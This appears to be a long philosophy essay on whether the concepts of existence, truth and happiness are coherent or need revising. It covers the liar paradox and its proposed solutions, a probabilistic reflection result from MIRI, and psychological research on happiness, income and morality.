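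The best reason for saying yes is that cropping has the same function as the quantifier. The philosopher Jason Turner has argued that languages of this kind still quantify, and only the name of the device is different. Putnam's puzzle supports him. If two tribes both spoke the language, and one accepted the sentence we get by cropping "has parts" while the other rejected it, they would disagree, or fail to disagree, in the same way as the atom counter and the sum counter.

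On the other hand, these speakers never pick out a particular thing and then say more about it. Their sentence about the barking dog might seem to them more like our "it is raining", which does not imply that there is a thing that rains. Shamik Dasgupta has used a language like this to argue that the most basic facts about the world are not about individual things. If he is right, our grammar has misled us about what those facts are like.

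The speakers seem to have our concept of existence but lack the idea that usually goes with it, of an object that we can name and then describe. Because we can translate their language sentence by sentence, they could learn our way of speaking from a logic textbook, and we could learn theirs. Eklund has raised the possibility of languages so alien that no such translation exists.

### What physics can change

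Physics gives a different reason to doubt that the world consists of individual things. If we toss two fair coins, there are four equally likely results, and we get one head and one tail half the time. But if two bosons of the same type are distributed between two equally likely states, in equilibrium we find one in each state only a third of the time. Swapping the particles does not produce a new arrangement, so there are three equally likely cases instead of four.

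Some physicists and philosophers, including Erwin Schrödinger, have concluded that such particles have no identity. There are two of them, but it makes no sense to ask which is which. Similarly, a bank account can contain two pounds without anything determining which one its owner paid in on Monday. Others reply that particles can be distinct without being distinguishable in the ordinary way. For example, each of the two electrons in a helium atom has a spin opposite to the other's but not to its own.

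This dispute bears on Quine's account. In 1948 he made fun of philosophers who believed in merely possible people by asking how many possible men were standing in a certain doorway, and whether the possible fat man was the same as the possible bald one. Quine saw no sense in talking about entities that we can't call identical with themselves and distinct from one another. If electrons are like that, we have to give up either his requirement or the claim that there are electrons. We would also need a new account of counting, because physicists would still say that there are two electrons in a helium atom, and logicians use identity to express "there are exactly two things".

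In quantum field theory, a field can even be in a state with no definite number of particles, so particles may not be the basic things that all of Hirsch's languages are supposed to describe. This would be awkward for one way of explaining quantifier variance, but its defenders could describe the shared facts in terms of fields.

A few proposals for combining quantum theory with gravity go further and hold that spacetime arises from something that is not itself in space or time, much as temperature arises from molecules that have no temperature of their own. None of these proposals has experimental confirmation. If "exist" meant "be somewhere at some time", they would imply that the most basic things do not exist. But Quine had already denied that the word means this. We say that the cube root of 27 exists without meaning that it is located anywhere. If Pegasus existed, he would have to be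 in space, but only because he would be a horse.

For Carnap, by contrast, being real in the framework of everyday things includes having a position in space and time. If these proposals succeeded, physicists would need a different framework for the most basic things. Carnap allowed for such changes. He wrote that if people confirmed reports from séances that a ball had moved out of a sealed box, it might be advisable to use four spatial coordinates. A theory in the physicists' new framework would still have sentences that begin with "there are", whatever came after those words.

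### What a discovery could revise

Most discoveries about existence concern what exists. Chemists found that there is no phlogiston, and physicists may find that there are no individual electrons, or that space is not fundamental. Such findings correct some concepts and show that others apply to nothing, but people report them all using "there is" in the same sense.

A discovery would change our view of what existing is only if it concerned the quantifier itself. If Hirsch is right, a superintelligence could find at most that our use of "there is" leaves some cases unsettled, such as whether a bicycle and its owner together make up a third thing. This rarely matters, and if it did, for example because a tax depended on how many objects a person owned, the legislature could define what counts as an object. If Sider is right, a superintelligence could find out which meaning of "there is" fits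 the structure of the world, or that none does and something like Quine's operators fits better. That would be a real discovery about existence, though our ordinary statements about chairs would remain true.

It is hard to see how the superintelligence could convince us. Archimedes could have watched his false gold separate into two metals, but no experiment could settle the dispute between the atom counter and the sum counter, because they expect the same results from every one. The superintelligence could argue only that one language gives a simpler or more fruitful theory. Carnap would accept this as a good reason to adopt the language, but deny that we learn anything further from it about what exists.

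## Truth: a concept whose own rules conflict

People can find a flaw in the concept of truth without experiments or unusual intelligence. Philosophers in ancient Greece already knew that a person who says "I am now lying" creates a paradox, and logicians have since worked out which assumptions produce it.

The main assumption is that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes them. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944), the Polish logician Alfred Tarski required a definition of truth to imply an equivalence of this kind for every sentence of the language. Donald Davidson later based a theory of meaning on this requirement.

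The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) divides the equivalence into two rules. Capture takes us from a sentence to the claim that it is true, and release takes us back. Truth is special because it obeys both rules, while many concepts obey only one. Knowledge, for example, obeys release because whatever somebody knows is so, but it doesn't obey capture because there are plenty of facts that nobody knows.

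### The liar

Let L be the sentence "L is not true".

1. Either L is true or L is not true. (Logicians call this the law of excluded middle.)
2. Suppose that L is true. By release, things are as L says, so L is not true. On this supposition L is both true and not true.
3. Suppose instead that L is not true. That is what L says, so we can assert L, and by capture L is true. Again L is both.
4. So in either case L is both true and not true.

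In standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence, a principle called explosion, so the problem isn't confined to L. For example, we can prove that 1 = 0 using the sentence "Either this sentence is not true or 1 = 0". If the sentence were not true, its first half would be right, which would make the whole sentence true. So it must be true, and one of its halves must hold. The first half doesn't, since the sentence is true, so 1 = 0. We could prove anything else in the same way.

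A natural reply is that L is neither true nor false. This works for "This sentence is false", but L states only that it is not true. If L is neither true nor false, then it is not true, just as it states, so it still seems to be true.

*Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke 1975) shows that ordinary remarks, not just sentences that refer to themselves, can lead to the same trouble by bad luck. Suppose Jones's only statement about the Watergate scandal is that most of what Nixon says about it is false. Nixon's own statements about it are evenly divided between true and false, apart from one more: "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." If Jones is right, Nixon's extra statement is true, so most of Nixon's statements are not false and Jones is wrong. If Jones is wrong, the extra statement is false, so most of Nixon's statements are false and Jones is right. Neither man need know that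 this has happened, and nobody could discover it by studying Jones's sentence alone. A general ban on self-reference also looks hopeless, because Kurt Gödel showed how to construct self-referential sentences using only arithmetic.

The concept of truth therefore seems to be incoherent, like the club's rules. Capture and release work until someone comes across a sentence like L, just as the club's rules worked until someone paid the fee but lost the vote.

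### Tarski's theorem

Tarski blamed the contradiction on two assumptions. The first was that the ordinary laws of logic hold. The second was that the language contains names for its own sentences and a word "true" that obeys the equivalence for all of them. He thought it superfluous even to discuss changing logic, so he gave up languages that meet the second assumption. He instead defined truth for one language, the object language, in another, the metalanguage, which must be richer in its logic. Defining truth for the metalanguage requires a third language, and so on without end.

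He also proved that this retreat is unavoidable for arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) states the result exactly. In any structure where the usual axioms of arithmetic hold, there is no formula θ(x) in the language of arithmetic such that, for every sentence φ of that language, θ holds of φ's code number if and only if φ is true in the structure.

The proof turns the liar paradox into an argument by contradiction. Gödel had shown how to give each sentence a number, so that claims about sentences become claims about numbers. Suppose some formula θ picked out exactly the numbers of the true sentences. Then we could use Gödel's method to write a sentence of arithmetic that holds if and only if θ does not hold of that sentence's own number. This sentence would be true if and only if it was not true. Every sentence of arithmetic is either true or not true, so no such formula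 exists.

This proof does not depend on how fast a reasoner thinks or how much it knows. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) concludes that no system reasoning in the language of arithmetic can define truth for all its own arithmetical sentences. A superintelligence could not do this either, just as it could not find a largest prime number. The same limit applies to some kinds of ideal learner. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* shows that arithmetic cannot define a probability function that takes the facts of arithmetic as fixed, because that definition would yield a definition of truth.

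But Kripke stresses that the theorem concerns classical languages, in which every predicate definitely applies or definitely fails to apply to each thing. The theorem also doesn't identify any truth that a reasoner can't discover. A superintelligence might evaluate every sentence of arithmetic that anyone ever showed it. It could also define arithmetical truth by moving to a richer language, but it would then lack a definition of truth for that language. As long as the theorem's conditions hold, it can't have a single definition of truth that covers everything it can say.

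The theorem's implications for English are less clear. Tarski pointed out that everyday language has no exactly specified structure, so the question of whether it is consistent has no exact meaning. He only guessed that an exact language as close as possible to ours would be inconsistent.

### Keeping the concept

English speakers don't use a series of words "true₁", "true₂" and so on, one for each level, and Kripke argued that they couldn't. Suppose John Dean, Nixon's lawyer, says that all of Nixon's statements about Watergate are false, and Nixon says the same about Dean's. Each means to include the other's remark, but on Tarski's scheme a statement can only concern the truth of statements at lower levels, so they can't both succeed. Yet we can often work out who is right. If anything else Dean has said about Watergate is true, Nixon's remark is false. If everything else Nixon has said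 about Watergate is also false, then Dean's remark is true.

Kripke's alternative uses a single word "true" but leaves some sentences without a truth value. He imagines explaining the word to someone who doesn't yet understand it. We tell her that she may call a sentence true whenever she may assert it, and deny that it is true whenever she may deny it. At first she can apply this rule only to sentences that don't contain the word, such as "snow is white". But if she finds that sentence in a newspaper, she can then assert that the newspaper contains a true sentence, and then that this assertion is true. More and more sentences get a truth value in this way, and none ever loses it. Eventually applying the rule again adds nothing, a stage Kripke calls a fixed point. At a fixed point, "snow is white" and "'snow is white' is true" have the same value, and the same holds for every other sentence,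 including those that contain the word "true".

The sentence "This sentence is true" has no value at the smallest fixed point, because to evaluate it she would need to have evaluated it already. She could decide to count it as true or as false, and each choice would give a different fixed point. In the terms used here, the concept is unsettled for this sentence. L, by contrast, has no value at any fixed point. If L had a value, "L is true" would have the same value, and "L is not true", which is L itself, would have the opposite one.

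This result is impressive because it gives a language its own truth predicate. When the facts about what Dean and Nixon said are enough to settle who is right, their remarks also get truth values without anyone assigning them levels in advance. The drawback is that the learner can't report what has happened to L. We want to say that L is not true, but if she said so in her own language, she would be asserting L and would then have to call it true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a central problem for this kind of approach is that it "cannot accurately state its own solution to the Liar".

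Hartry Field, whose account of "mass" appeared earlier, tried to repair this in *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008). He keeps capture and release for every sentence and rejects step 1 of the derivation, the claim that L is either true or not true. He still accepts excluded middle for sentences about snow and arithmetic. Field also adds a new kind of "if", because in Kripke's simplest version even "if L, then L" fails to be true, and the word "determinately", which lets him say that L is not determinately true. But the new word also allows the sentence "This sentence is not determinately true", which raises a similar problem. Philosophers call problems of this kind revenge paradoxes. Field answers that this sentence is not determinately determinately true, and he has an endless series of ever stronger operators for the sentences that follow.

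The philosopher Graham Priest accepts the derivation through step 4. He thinks L is both true and not true, and he rejects explosion, the rule that everything follows from a contradiction. He can say what is wrong with L much more easily than Field can, but he has more difficulty saying that an ordinary sentence is *only* true, since for him a true sentence can also be untrue. Curry's paradox, a related puzzle, needs separate treatment. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then 1 = 0". Suppose it is true. Then by release, if it is true, 1 = 0, and so 1 = 0. This shows that if the sentence is true, 1 = 0. But that is the sentence itself, so by capture it is true, and therefore 1 = 0. The argument never uses a contradiction, so rejecting explosion doesn't block it, and Priest must also restrict the rules for "if".

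One reason to go to such lengths to protect capture and release is deflationism, the view that there is little more to truth than these rules. On this view, giving up the rules would mean giving up the concept. Deflationists think the word "true" is useful because it lets us endorse things we can't list. For example, someone who accepts a theory with infinitely many consequences can say "everything that follows from it is true".

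Paul Horwich, a deflationist, proposed keeping all the equivalences except those that cause trouble. In 1992 Vann McGee showed that this proposal doesn't single out any one theory. There are uncountably many ways to keep as many equivalences as consistency allows, and no computer program could list the equivalences in any of the resulting collections, even with unlimited time. Horwich's proposal would thus replace an incoherent concept with an indeterminate one, and more computing power wouldn't help to choose among the candidates.

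### Replacing the concept

The philosopher Kevin Scharp, in *Replacing Truth* (2013), takes these difficulties as evidence that capture and release belong to the concept of truth and that the concept is inconsistent. He still thinks truth is useful, but for certain theoretical purposes he wants to replace it with two concepts, ascending truth and descending truth. As Eklund explains, each obeys one of the two rules. Capture lets us infer from a sentence that it is ascending true, and release lets us infer a sentence from the claim that it is descending true. Each inference fails in reverse for some sentences.

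Each concept has its own liar sentence. For ascending truth, let A be the sentence "A is not ascending true". Suppose that A is not ascending true. This supposition is A itself, so we can assert A and infer that it is ascending true, which contradicts the supposition. So A is ascending true, and what it states is wrong. This is not a contradiction, because we cannot infer a sentence from its ascending truth.

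Let D be "D is not descending true". Suppose D is descending true. Then we can infer D, which contradicts the supposition. So D is not descending true. This is D itself, so we have proved D. The reasoning again stops there, because proving a sentence does not allow us to call it descending true.

| Sentence | Are things as it says? | Ascending true? | Descending true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Snow is white" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
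| A: "A is not ascending true" | No | Yes | No |
| D: "D is not descending true" | Yes | Yes | No |

Scharp compares this to what physicists did with mass. Rest mass and relativistic mass agree closely for slow bodies, and ascending and descending truth agree for ordinary sentences, so people could manage with one word in each case. The comparison is a good one, but Newtonians needed fast particles or a new theory to see that their principles conflicted, whereas anyone who understands "true" can derive the contradiction by reasoning alone.

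An obvious drawback of his proposal is that anyone who accepts it must assert D while admitting that D is not descending true, and must grant that A is ascending true while denying A. Field and others have criticised Kripke-style theories for the same kind of mismatch between what one asserts and what one calls true. In *Truth, the liar, and relativism*, Scharp appeals to the pattern of failures in earlier attempts to solve the paradoxes. This is reasonable evidence, but every theory discussed here, including his, requires us to deny something we would ordinarily say about truth.

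In *Conceptual Marxism and Truth*, Greenough (2016) calls the method radical because it would replace the word "true" as well as the concept, and he says only Tarski had attempted anything like it. Tarski thought that if philosophers ended up with several clear conceptions of truth, they should give each its own name, and he wouldn't have minded if a congress had voted to call his "frue".

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Field also revises the concept, since his "true" lacks excluded middle for some sentences, and Scharp keeps the old concept for everyday purposes. In the sense used here, the incoherence undermines the concept for a linguist who wants a single theory of what every English sentence means, including the sentences about truth, but not for someone who asks whether it is true that the shop is shut.

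### A system that estimates its own beliefs

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a way round Tarski's theorem with artificial reasoners in mind, and found one in work connected with a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls their result a "loophole" in the theorem. A sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol for the probabilities that a system assigns to its own sentences.

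Let P(φ) be the probability the system gives to a sentence φ, and let P('φ') be the system's own expression for that probability. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* states the reflection principle in two forms. For every sentence φ and all numbers a and b:

- if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1
- if P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b

The first form means that if the probability lies strictly between two bounds, the system is certain that it does. The second means that if the system assigns a nonzero chance to the probability being within two bounds, then the probability does lie within them.

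Yudkowsky tests this on the sentence G, "You assign this sentence a probability below 30 per cent." If the system gave G a probability of 20 per cent, the reflection principle would make it certain that its probability for G was below 30 per cent. It would then be certain of G, so the probability would be 100 per cent. If it gave G 50 per cent, it would be certain that the probability was above 30 per cent, so G would get zero. The only stable value is exactly 30 per cent. At that value, the principle makes the system certain that the probability lies between 29.99 and 30.01 per cent, but the system remains unsure which side of 30 it is on and gives a 30 per cent chance that it is slightly under.

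This uncertainty is essential to the result. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers a sentence λ, "λ does not have probability 1", and adds the principle that a system that is certain of something is also certain that it is certain. If λ had probability 1, the system would be certain that it did, and therefore certain that λ was false. It can't be certain of both λ and its negation, so λ does not have probability 1. But this proves λ, so λ should have probability 1. Christiano and his colleagues avoid this contradiction because their system never knows its own probabilities exactly. It gives λ probability 1 while being certain that the probability is very slightly less. It is therefore certain of something false about itself, though the error is smaller than any positive fraction.

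That is a very small drawback compared with a contradiction, but the result has other limits. The proof shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but not how to compute one. The result was meant to help a machine trust a successor that reasons with the same mathematics, and Yudkowsky said that this had not yet been shown. The reflection principle is also a fact about the system that we state from outside, and ideally the system would believe it too. But a later post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, presents an impossibility result for systems that satisfy the principle from outside. Such a system can't assign any positive probability to the joint claim that its probabilities are coherent and that it obeys an inner version of the principle. Tarski's theorem still holds, since the system no longer specifies exactly which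 of its sentences are true, only roughly how likely it finds them.

### Why care about truth?

Even if somebody solved the liar paradox perfectly, the American philosopher Stephen Stich would still ask why we should want our beliefs to be true. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), he treats beliefs as states of the brain, and truth as depending on a mapping from those states to conditions in the world. A belief is true if the condition paired with it holds. But many mappings are possible. On the causal account of reference, a belief about water concerns H₂O. On another mapping it concerns anything that fills lakes and quenches thirst, so the hypothetical substance XYZ would count too. Stich gives the alternatives names such as TRUTH* and TRUTH**. Our intuitions favour one mapping, but he thinks this is largely an accident of how we grew up, and that other people might have inherited a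 different one. He therefore asks why we should value truth more than TRUTH*.

Stich doubts that we should value true beliefs for helping us get what we want, since false ones sometimes help more. In his example, Harry correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. If he had believed that it left an hour later, he would have lived. On some other mapping, the belief that would have saved him counts as true*. Stich concludes that we should judge ways of thinking by how well they bring about whatever people value, and stop treating truth as the goal.

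The story shows that a true belief can be fatal, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to aim for something other than true beliefs. To know which false belief about the timetable would save him, Harry would need another true belief, that the plane was going to crash. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith made a related point in 1993. To find out which ways of thinking get us what we value, we need methods that tell us their effects accurately. Stich's own standard therefore gives us a reason to care about truth, whatever else we value.

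Deflationists answer more simply that if I want my belief that the brakes work to be true, I just want the brakes to work, and I don't need to choose a mapping first. Stich could ask what makes my brain state a belief about brakes and not about brakes*, and deflationism alone doesn't settle that. But a driver approaching a red light cares whether the brakes work, however philosophers classify her brain states.

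The alternatives also differ less in practice than their number suggests. There is no XYZ on Earth, so every belief that anyone here has about the local water is true if and only if it is true*. A traveller to Twin Earth could have beliefs with one property but not the other. The broader mapping would be useful to her if she were thirsty, but not if she were doing chemistry. A superintelligence with unusual interests might likewise find some other mapping more convenient than ours. This would not show that our true beliefs were mistaken, and the machine would still need accurate beliefs about things like brakes.

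### Does the critic refute himself?

Paul Churchland wanted to abandon the concept of belief. In a 1981 paper, "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes", he argued that our everyday theory of the mind had made little progress since the ancient Greeks. It does not explain sleep, mental illness, memory or how someone catches a ball on the run, and it fits badly with what scientists are learning about the brain. He expected a mature neuroscience to replace this theory, including its concept of belief. He also came to doubt that truth, as a property of sentences, is the main aim or product of what brains do.

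Many readers have felt that this position must be self-defeating. The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker developed the charge most fully in *Saving Belief* (1987), where she calls the position a kind of cognitive suicide. Churchland asserts that there are no beliefs, but whether a speaker is asserting something, lying or merely making noises seems to depend on what the speaker believes and intends. If nobody believes anything, it is unclear how Churchland's sentence could be a claim, or what he wants from his readers, since to accept a thesis is to believe it.

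Churchland had already answered an earlier version of this objection with a parody. In it, someone who believes that living things need a vital spirit hears a critic deny this. He replies that the critic refutes himself, because without a vital spirit the critic would be dead and his words would mean nothing. This reply fails because it assumes that life requires a vital spirit, which is the point in dispute. Churchland thinks his opponents likewise assume that meaningful speech requires belief.

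The parody succeeds against the claim that Churchland contradicts himself. "There are no beliefs" implies that there are beliefs only if we add that every assertion expresses a belief, and that premise comes from the theory he rejects. The rules for the word "true", however, are enough to refute "Nothing is true". If that sentence were true, then by release nothing would be true, including the sentence itself, so it cannot be true.

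Baker has a better case if we read her as asking for an explanation. Critics of vital spirit could eventually explain how a body stays alive without one, through breathing, digestion and the chemistry of cells. Churchland had no comparable account of how a speaker can make a claim, or an honest mistake, without believing anything. He could only expect neuroscientists to produce one. His readers therefore could not yet do what he recommended, though this doesn't show that he was wrong.

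The argument against the ordinary concept of truth avoids both difficulties. Someone who derives the contradiction from L doesn't have to assert that nothing is true, or even endorse capture and release. She only has to show that rules her opponents accept lead to a contradiction, as a member could do with the rules of the club. Scharp also supplies the two concepts meant to replace truth, so people can try them before deciding whether to give it up. A superintelligence that recommended giving up belief would need to provide the account that Churchland lacked, in terms we could learn to use. If it couldn't, its conclusion might still be correct, but we could act on it only by continuing to believe things.

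## Happiness: one word for several things

People have long used the word "happy" for several different things, and they still do, though nobody has derived a contradiction from it. In 1812 President James Madison spoke of "the happy condition of our country", which he attributed to easy subsistence and high wages. In 2003 President George W. Bush said that older people who were happy with Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, should be able to keep their coverage. Madison was describing the country's good fortune rather than a feeling, whereas Bush was talking about people who were pleased.

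In *Concepts of happiness across time and cultures* (2013), Oishi, Graham and colleagues traced this change. They asked collaborators in 30 nations for the local word closest to "happiness" and its definition in the most authoritative dictionary. Luck or good fortune appeared in 24 of the 30 definitions, all except those from the United States, Spain, Argentina, Ecuador, India and Kenya. Definitions could differ even between countries that share a language, since the Australian dictionary included good fortune and the American one did not. The Norwegian entry for *lykke* gives destiny as the first sense and enjoyment as the fourth.

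American dictionaries used to include luck too. Webster's listed it in 1850, but by 1961 the editors had marked "good fortune" as archaic. Around 1920, presidents mostly stopped using "happy" to mean "fortunate" in their annual addresses to Congress. In American books, "happy nation" was nearly three times as common as "happy person" before 1920, and "happy person" was more than five times as common afterwards. Oishi and colleagues suggest that the meaning changed because Americans came to feel more in control of their lives as they grew richer, though much else changed over those two centuries.

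They also found that people report being less happy in nations whose dictionaries define happiness as luck (a correlation of about −0.4). One possible reason is that the word refers to something rarer in those nations. If so, international happiness rankings partly reflect differences in what the word means.

A change of meaning does not by itself undermine a concept. "Silly" once meant blessed, but nobody concludes from this that silliness is a confused idea. If English speakers had just exchanged one clear concept of happiness for another, the change would be a problem only for historians reading Madison. But "happiness" might now refer to any of at least four things.

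### Four candidates

On the simplest view, people are happy when they have much more pleasure than pain. The American philosopher Fred Feldman defends a version in which pleasure is an attitude rather than a sensation, so a man can take pleasure in the quiet of his house without feeling anything in particular.

A second candidate is life satisfaction, a person's judgement that her life as a whole is going well. Feldman objects that someone absorbed in her work and family may go for months without making this judgement and still be happy. We could say that she would make it if asked, but the question might change her mood, and then her answer would be poor evidence about the months before.

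The philosopher Daniel Haybron prefers a third candidate, a person's emotional condition. This includes her moods, how calm and confident she is, and how easily things upset her. Eating a biscuit is pleasant but usually doesn't change her emotional condition, and someone can enjoy small pleasures all evening while being anxious underneath.

The last candidate is a life that goes well for the person who lives it, which philosophers usually call well-being. Translators use "happiness" in this sense for Aristotle's *eudaimonia*. Aristotle denied that Priam, the king of Troy, had such a life, because he lost his family and his city in a war, even though he was virtuous. Well-being may therefore depend on facts the person does not know. To test whether ordinary speakers use "happy" in this way, Haybron gave people a story about a man who thinks everything in his life is going well when it is actually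 going terribly. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009) reports that people said the man was happy but did not have well-being.

### Money, mood and satisfaction

Which candidate we chose would hardly matter if they always went together, but research on income once seemed to show clearly that they do not. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a survey of Americans. People with higher incomes evaluated their lives more favourably all the way up the scale. But *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* recounts that above about $75,000 a year, higher income no longer went with better daily emotions.

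Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such limit. He prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Average mood rose with the logarithm of income, well beyond $200,000. Each doubling of income therefore went with about the same improvement in mood, whether from $25,000 to $50,000 or from $100,000 to $200,000.

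The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found that mood levelled off only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, which they could not distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile it hardly changed, and among the happiest people it became steeper. They suggest that above a certain income, money does not relieve the miseries that remain, such as bereavement and clinical depression.

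The 2010 study missed this because participants could answer only yes or no when asked whether they had felt, say, enjoyment during a lot of the previous day. Most people with high incomes said yes to nearly all the positive items, so Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness and could not distinguish contented people from delighted ones. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a dementia test, which doesn't show who is clever because most healthy people pass it easily.

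Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the new account took its $100,000 threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it from the phone data. The method also allows happiness to jump at the threshold, which would be hard to explain.

The dispute is a reason not to split a concept too quickly. Part of the apparent difference in how mood and life satisfaction respond to money came from survey questions that were too coarse. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, likewise finds that when researchers measure mood with finer scales, it is clearly linked to economic development, as life satisfaction is.

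But two quantities can both rise with income and still rank people differently. Income and mood were only very weakly correlated in the phone data, at 0.09. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between households on $15,000 and those on $250,000. *Association of experienced and evaluative well-being with health in nine countries* found the best balance of positive over negative emotion in Ghana and South Africa, but the highest life evaluations in Finland.

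### Two policies

Suppose a town council can afford one of two policies and wants the one that will make residents happier. Shorter working hours would give people more time with their friends. Free training would lead many of them into jobs they would find tiring but be proud to have. The council asks a superintelligence to predict the lasting effects and gets these (invented) figures, each on a scale of 0 to 100.

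| Policy | Change in average mood | Change in average life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter hours | +6 | +1 |
| Free training | −2 | +10 |

Shorter hours are better for mood, and training is better for life satisfaction. If the council gives the two measures equal weight, training has the higher average, at 4 points to 3.5.

This assumes that a point of mood is worth as much as a point of satisfaction. The council's statistician might instead measure each change against how much residents already differ. If the standard deviation is 10 points for mood and 20 for satisfaction, shorter hours raise mood by 0.6 of a standard deviation and satisfaction by 0.05, an average of 0.325. Training lowers mood by 0.2 and raises satisfaction by 0.5, an average of 0.15. Shorter hours now score higher, although the council still weights the two measures equally.

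The forecasts are perfect by assumption, so better forecasts would not help. The council could hold a vote, and that might be the best way to choose. But a vote would show which policy residents prefer, and that is not obviously the policy that would make them happier.

### Does a happy person have to be good?

Philosophers since Plato have suspected that a wicked person cannot really be happy, however he feels. *True Happiness*, by Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, tested whether ordinary people agree. In one story, a children's nurse called Sarah loves her job, feels good almost every day and is highly satisfied with her life. In one version she gives the children vitamins that taste like sweets, and in the other she puts pesticide in the vitamins and children die. Participants rated the statement "Sarah is happy" from 1 to 7. The researchers kept only the answers of people who had understood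 that she felt good, rarely felt bad and was satisfied.

In the first study, 269 people read about one character each. The good characters scored 6.34 on average and the bad ones 5.44, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. Another 184 people read both versions of a story, so they could see that only the morality had changed, and the difference was still 0.55. Experts on happiness gave much the same answers as everyone else.

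Two studies suggest that people don't rate bad characters as less happy simply because they dislike granting something good to someone bad. In one, some participants watched a lecture on research linking happiness to selfishness and poor health. They came to think less highly of happiness but still rated the bad characters as much less happy. In the other, participants rated a violent white supremacist as slightly happier than a shallow liar (5.74 against 5.23), whereas dislike should have produced the opposite result.

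People did not seem to think that the bad characters felt worse, either. They gave the good and bad characters almost identical ratings when asked whether the character "feels good" (6.60 and 6.57), but rated the bad characters lower when asked whether the character "is happy" (6.59 and 5.87). In the last study, a terrible job or poverty made people much less likely to call someone happy, but this effect nearly vanished once they learned that the person felt good and was satisfied. Immorality still lowered the average rating from 6.29 to 4.93 under the same conditions. Phillips and colleagues conclude that morality is one of the criteria in the ordinary concept of happiness.

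Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, looked again at the people who had read both versions. Two thirds of them had rated the good and bad characters as equally happy, so the whole difference in ratings came from the other third. Some of that third said the bad character must be mentally ill or secretly miserable.

For their own experiments, Kneer and Haybron therefore chose wrongdoing that the character's society approved of, which a person might find easier to live with. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, 283 people compared pairs of characters, such as a cheerful slave owner and an equally cheerful doctor in the American South of the early 1800s. Immorality lowered ratings of happiness by only 0.36 standard deviations, but lowered ratings of whether the person "leads a good life" by 1.02. About three quarters of participants saw no difference in happiness.

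Two later experiments, summarized in a Cognitive Science Society publication, may explain the original result. People also judged whether the characters had inner harmony. They thought bad characters had less of it, and this statistically accounted for their judging those characters less happy. When the story said that a bad character was at peace with himself, people judged him as happy as a good one. This fits the earlier answers about feeling good, since a person may feel good on most days without being at peace.

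Most speakers, then, probably do not make morality a condition of happiness. The experiments give more support to Haybron's candidate, because a person's emotional condition includes inner peace, which a simple balance of pleasure over pain leaves out. *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* asked people in several countries what happiness was for them, and inner harmony was also a leading answer there, though some of them may have named what makes them happy rather than what happiness is.

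But when Kneer and Haybron asked people directly, about one in five said they would call someone happy only if the person was also moral. So two people could agree about everything the slave owner did and felt, and still disagree about whether he was happy.

### Wanting and liking

Someone who needs a precise goal might choose pleasure instead, which seems easy to recognise. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their brains. Many researchers concluded that these were the brain's pleasure centres.

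The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues later showed that an animal can want something without liking it. *On the physiology of jouissance* explains how they measured the two separately. To measure liking, they watched the animal's face as it tasted something, since some facial reactions to taste are similar across species. To measure wanting, they recorded how much effort the animal would make to get a reward. Drugs that interfere with dopamine did not change rats' facial reactions to sugar. Raising dopamine activity in people is not enough to give them pleasure, either.

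In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge traces wanting to a large and robust dopamine system, and liking to a network of small "hedonic hotspots" that is much easier to disrupt. He suggests this difference may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. The hotspots rely mainly on the brain's own opioids, according to *Reward Processing and Circuit Dysregulation in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*.

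Olds and Milner's rats plainly wanted the electrical brain stimulation they got by pressing a lever, but the pressing does not show that they liked it. What people pursue may not show what they enjoy, either. A smoker may enjoy cigarettes less every year and still want them just as much. A machine that tried to learn what makes us happy by watching our choices could end up supplying more of what we crave, whether or not we enjoyed it.

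### Is pleasure one kind of thing?

Even liking might cover several different things. A warm bath, a good joke and the solution to a hard problem can all be pleasant, but they hardly feel alike. This raises what philosophers call the heterogeneity problem, which is to explain what makes them all pleasures if they have no feeling in common.

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick could find nothing that all pleasures share except that the person having them finds them desirable. Many philosophers have followed him in saying that an experience is a pleasure if we want it, or like it, for its own sake. Berridge's work suggests that wanting is the wrong attitude, because wanting and enjoyment can each occur without the other. Liking is more promising, but if liking an experience just means taking pleasure in it, the explanation is circular.

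The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested that pleasantness may be like loudness. A trumpet and a drum sound different, and no separate sound of loudness accompanies them both, but one can still be louder than the other. Similarly, very different experiences might vary in pleasantness without sharing a separate feeling of pleasantness.

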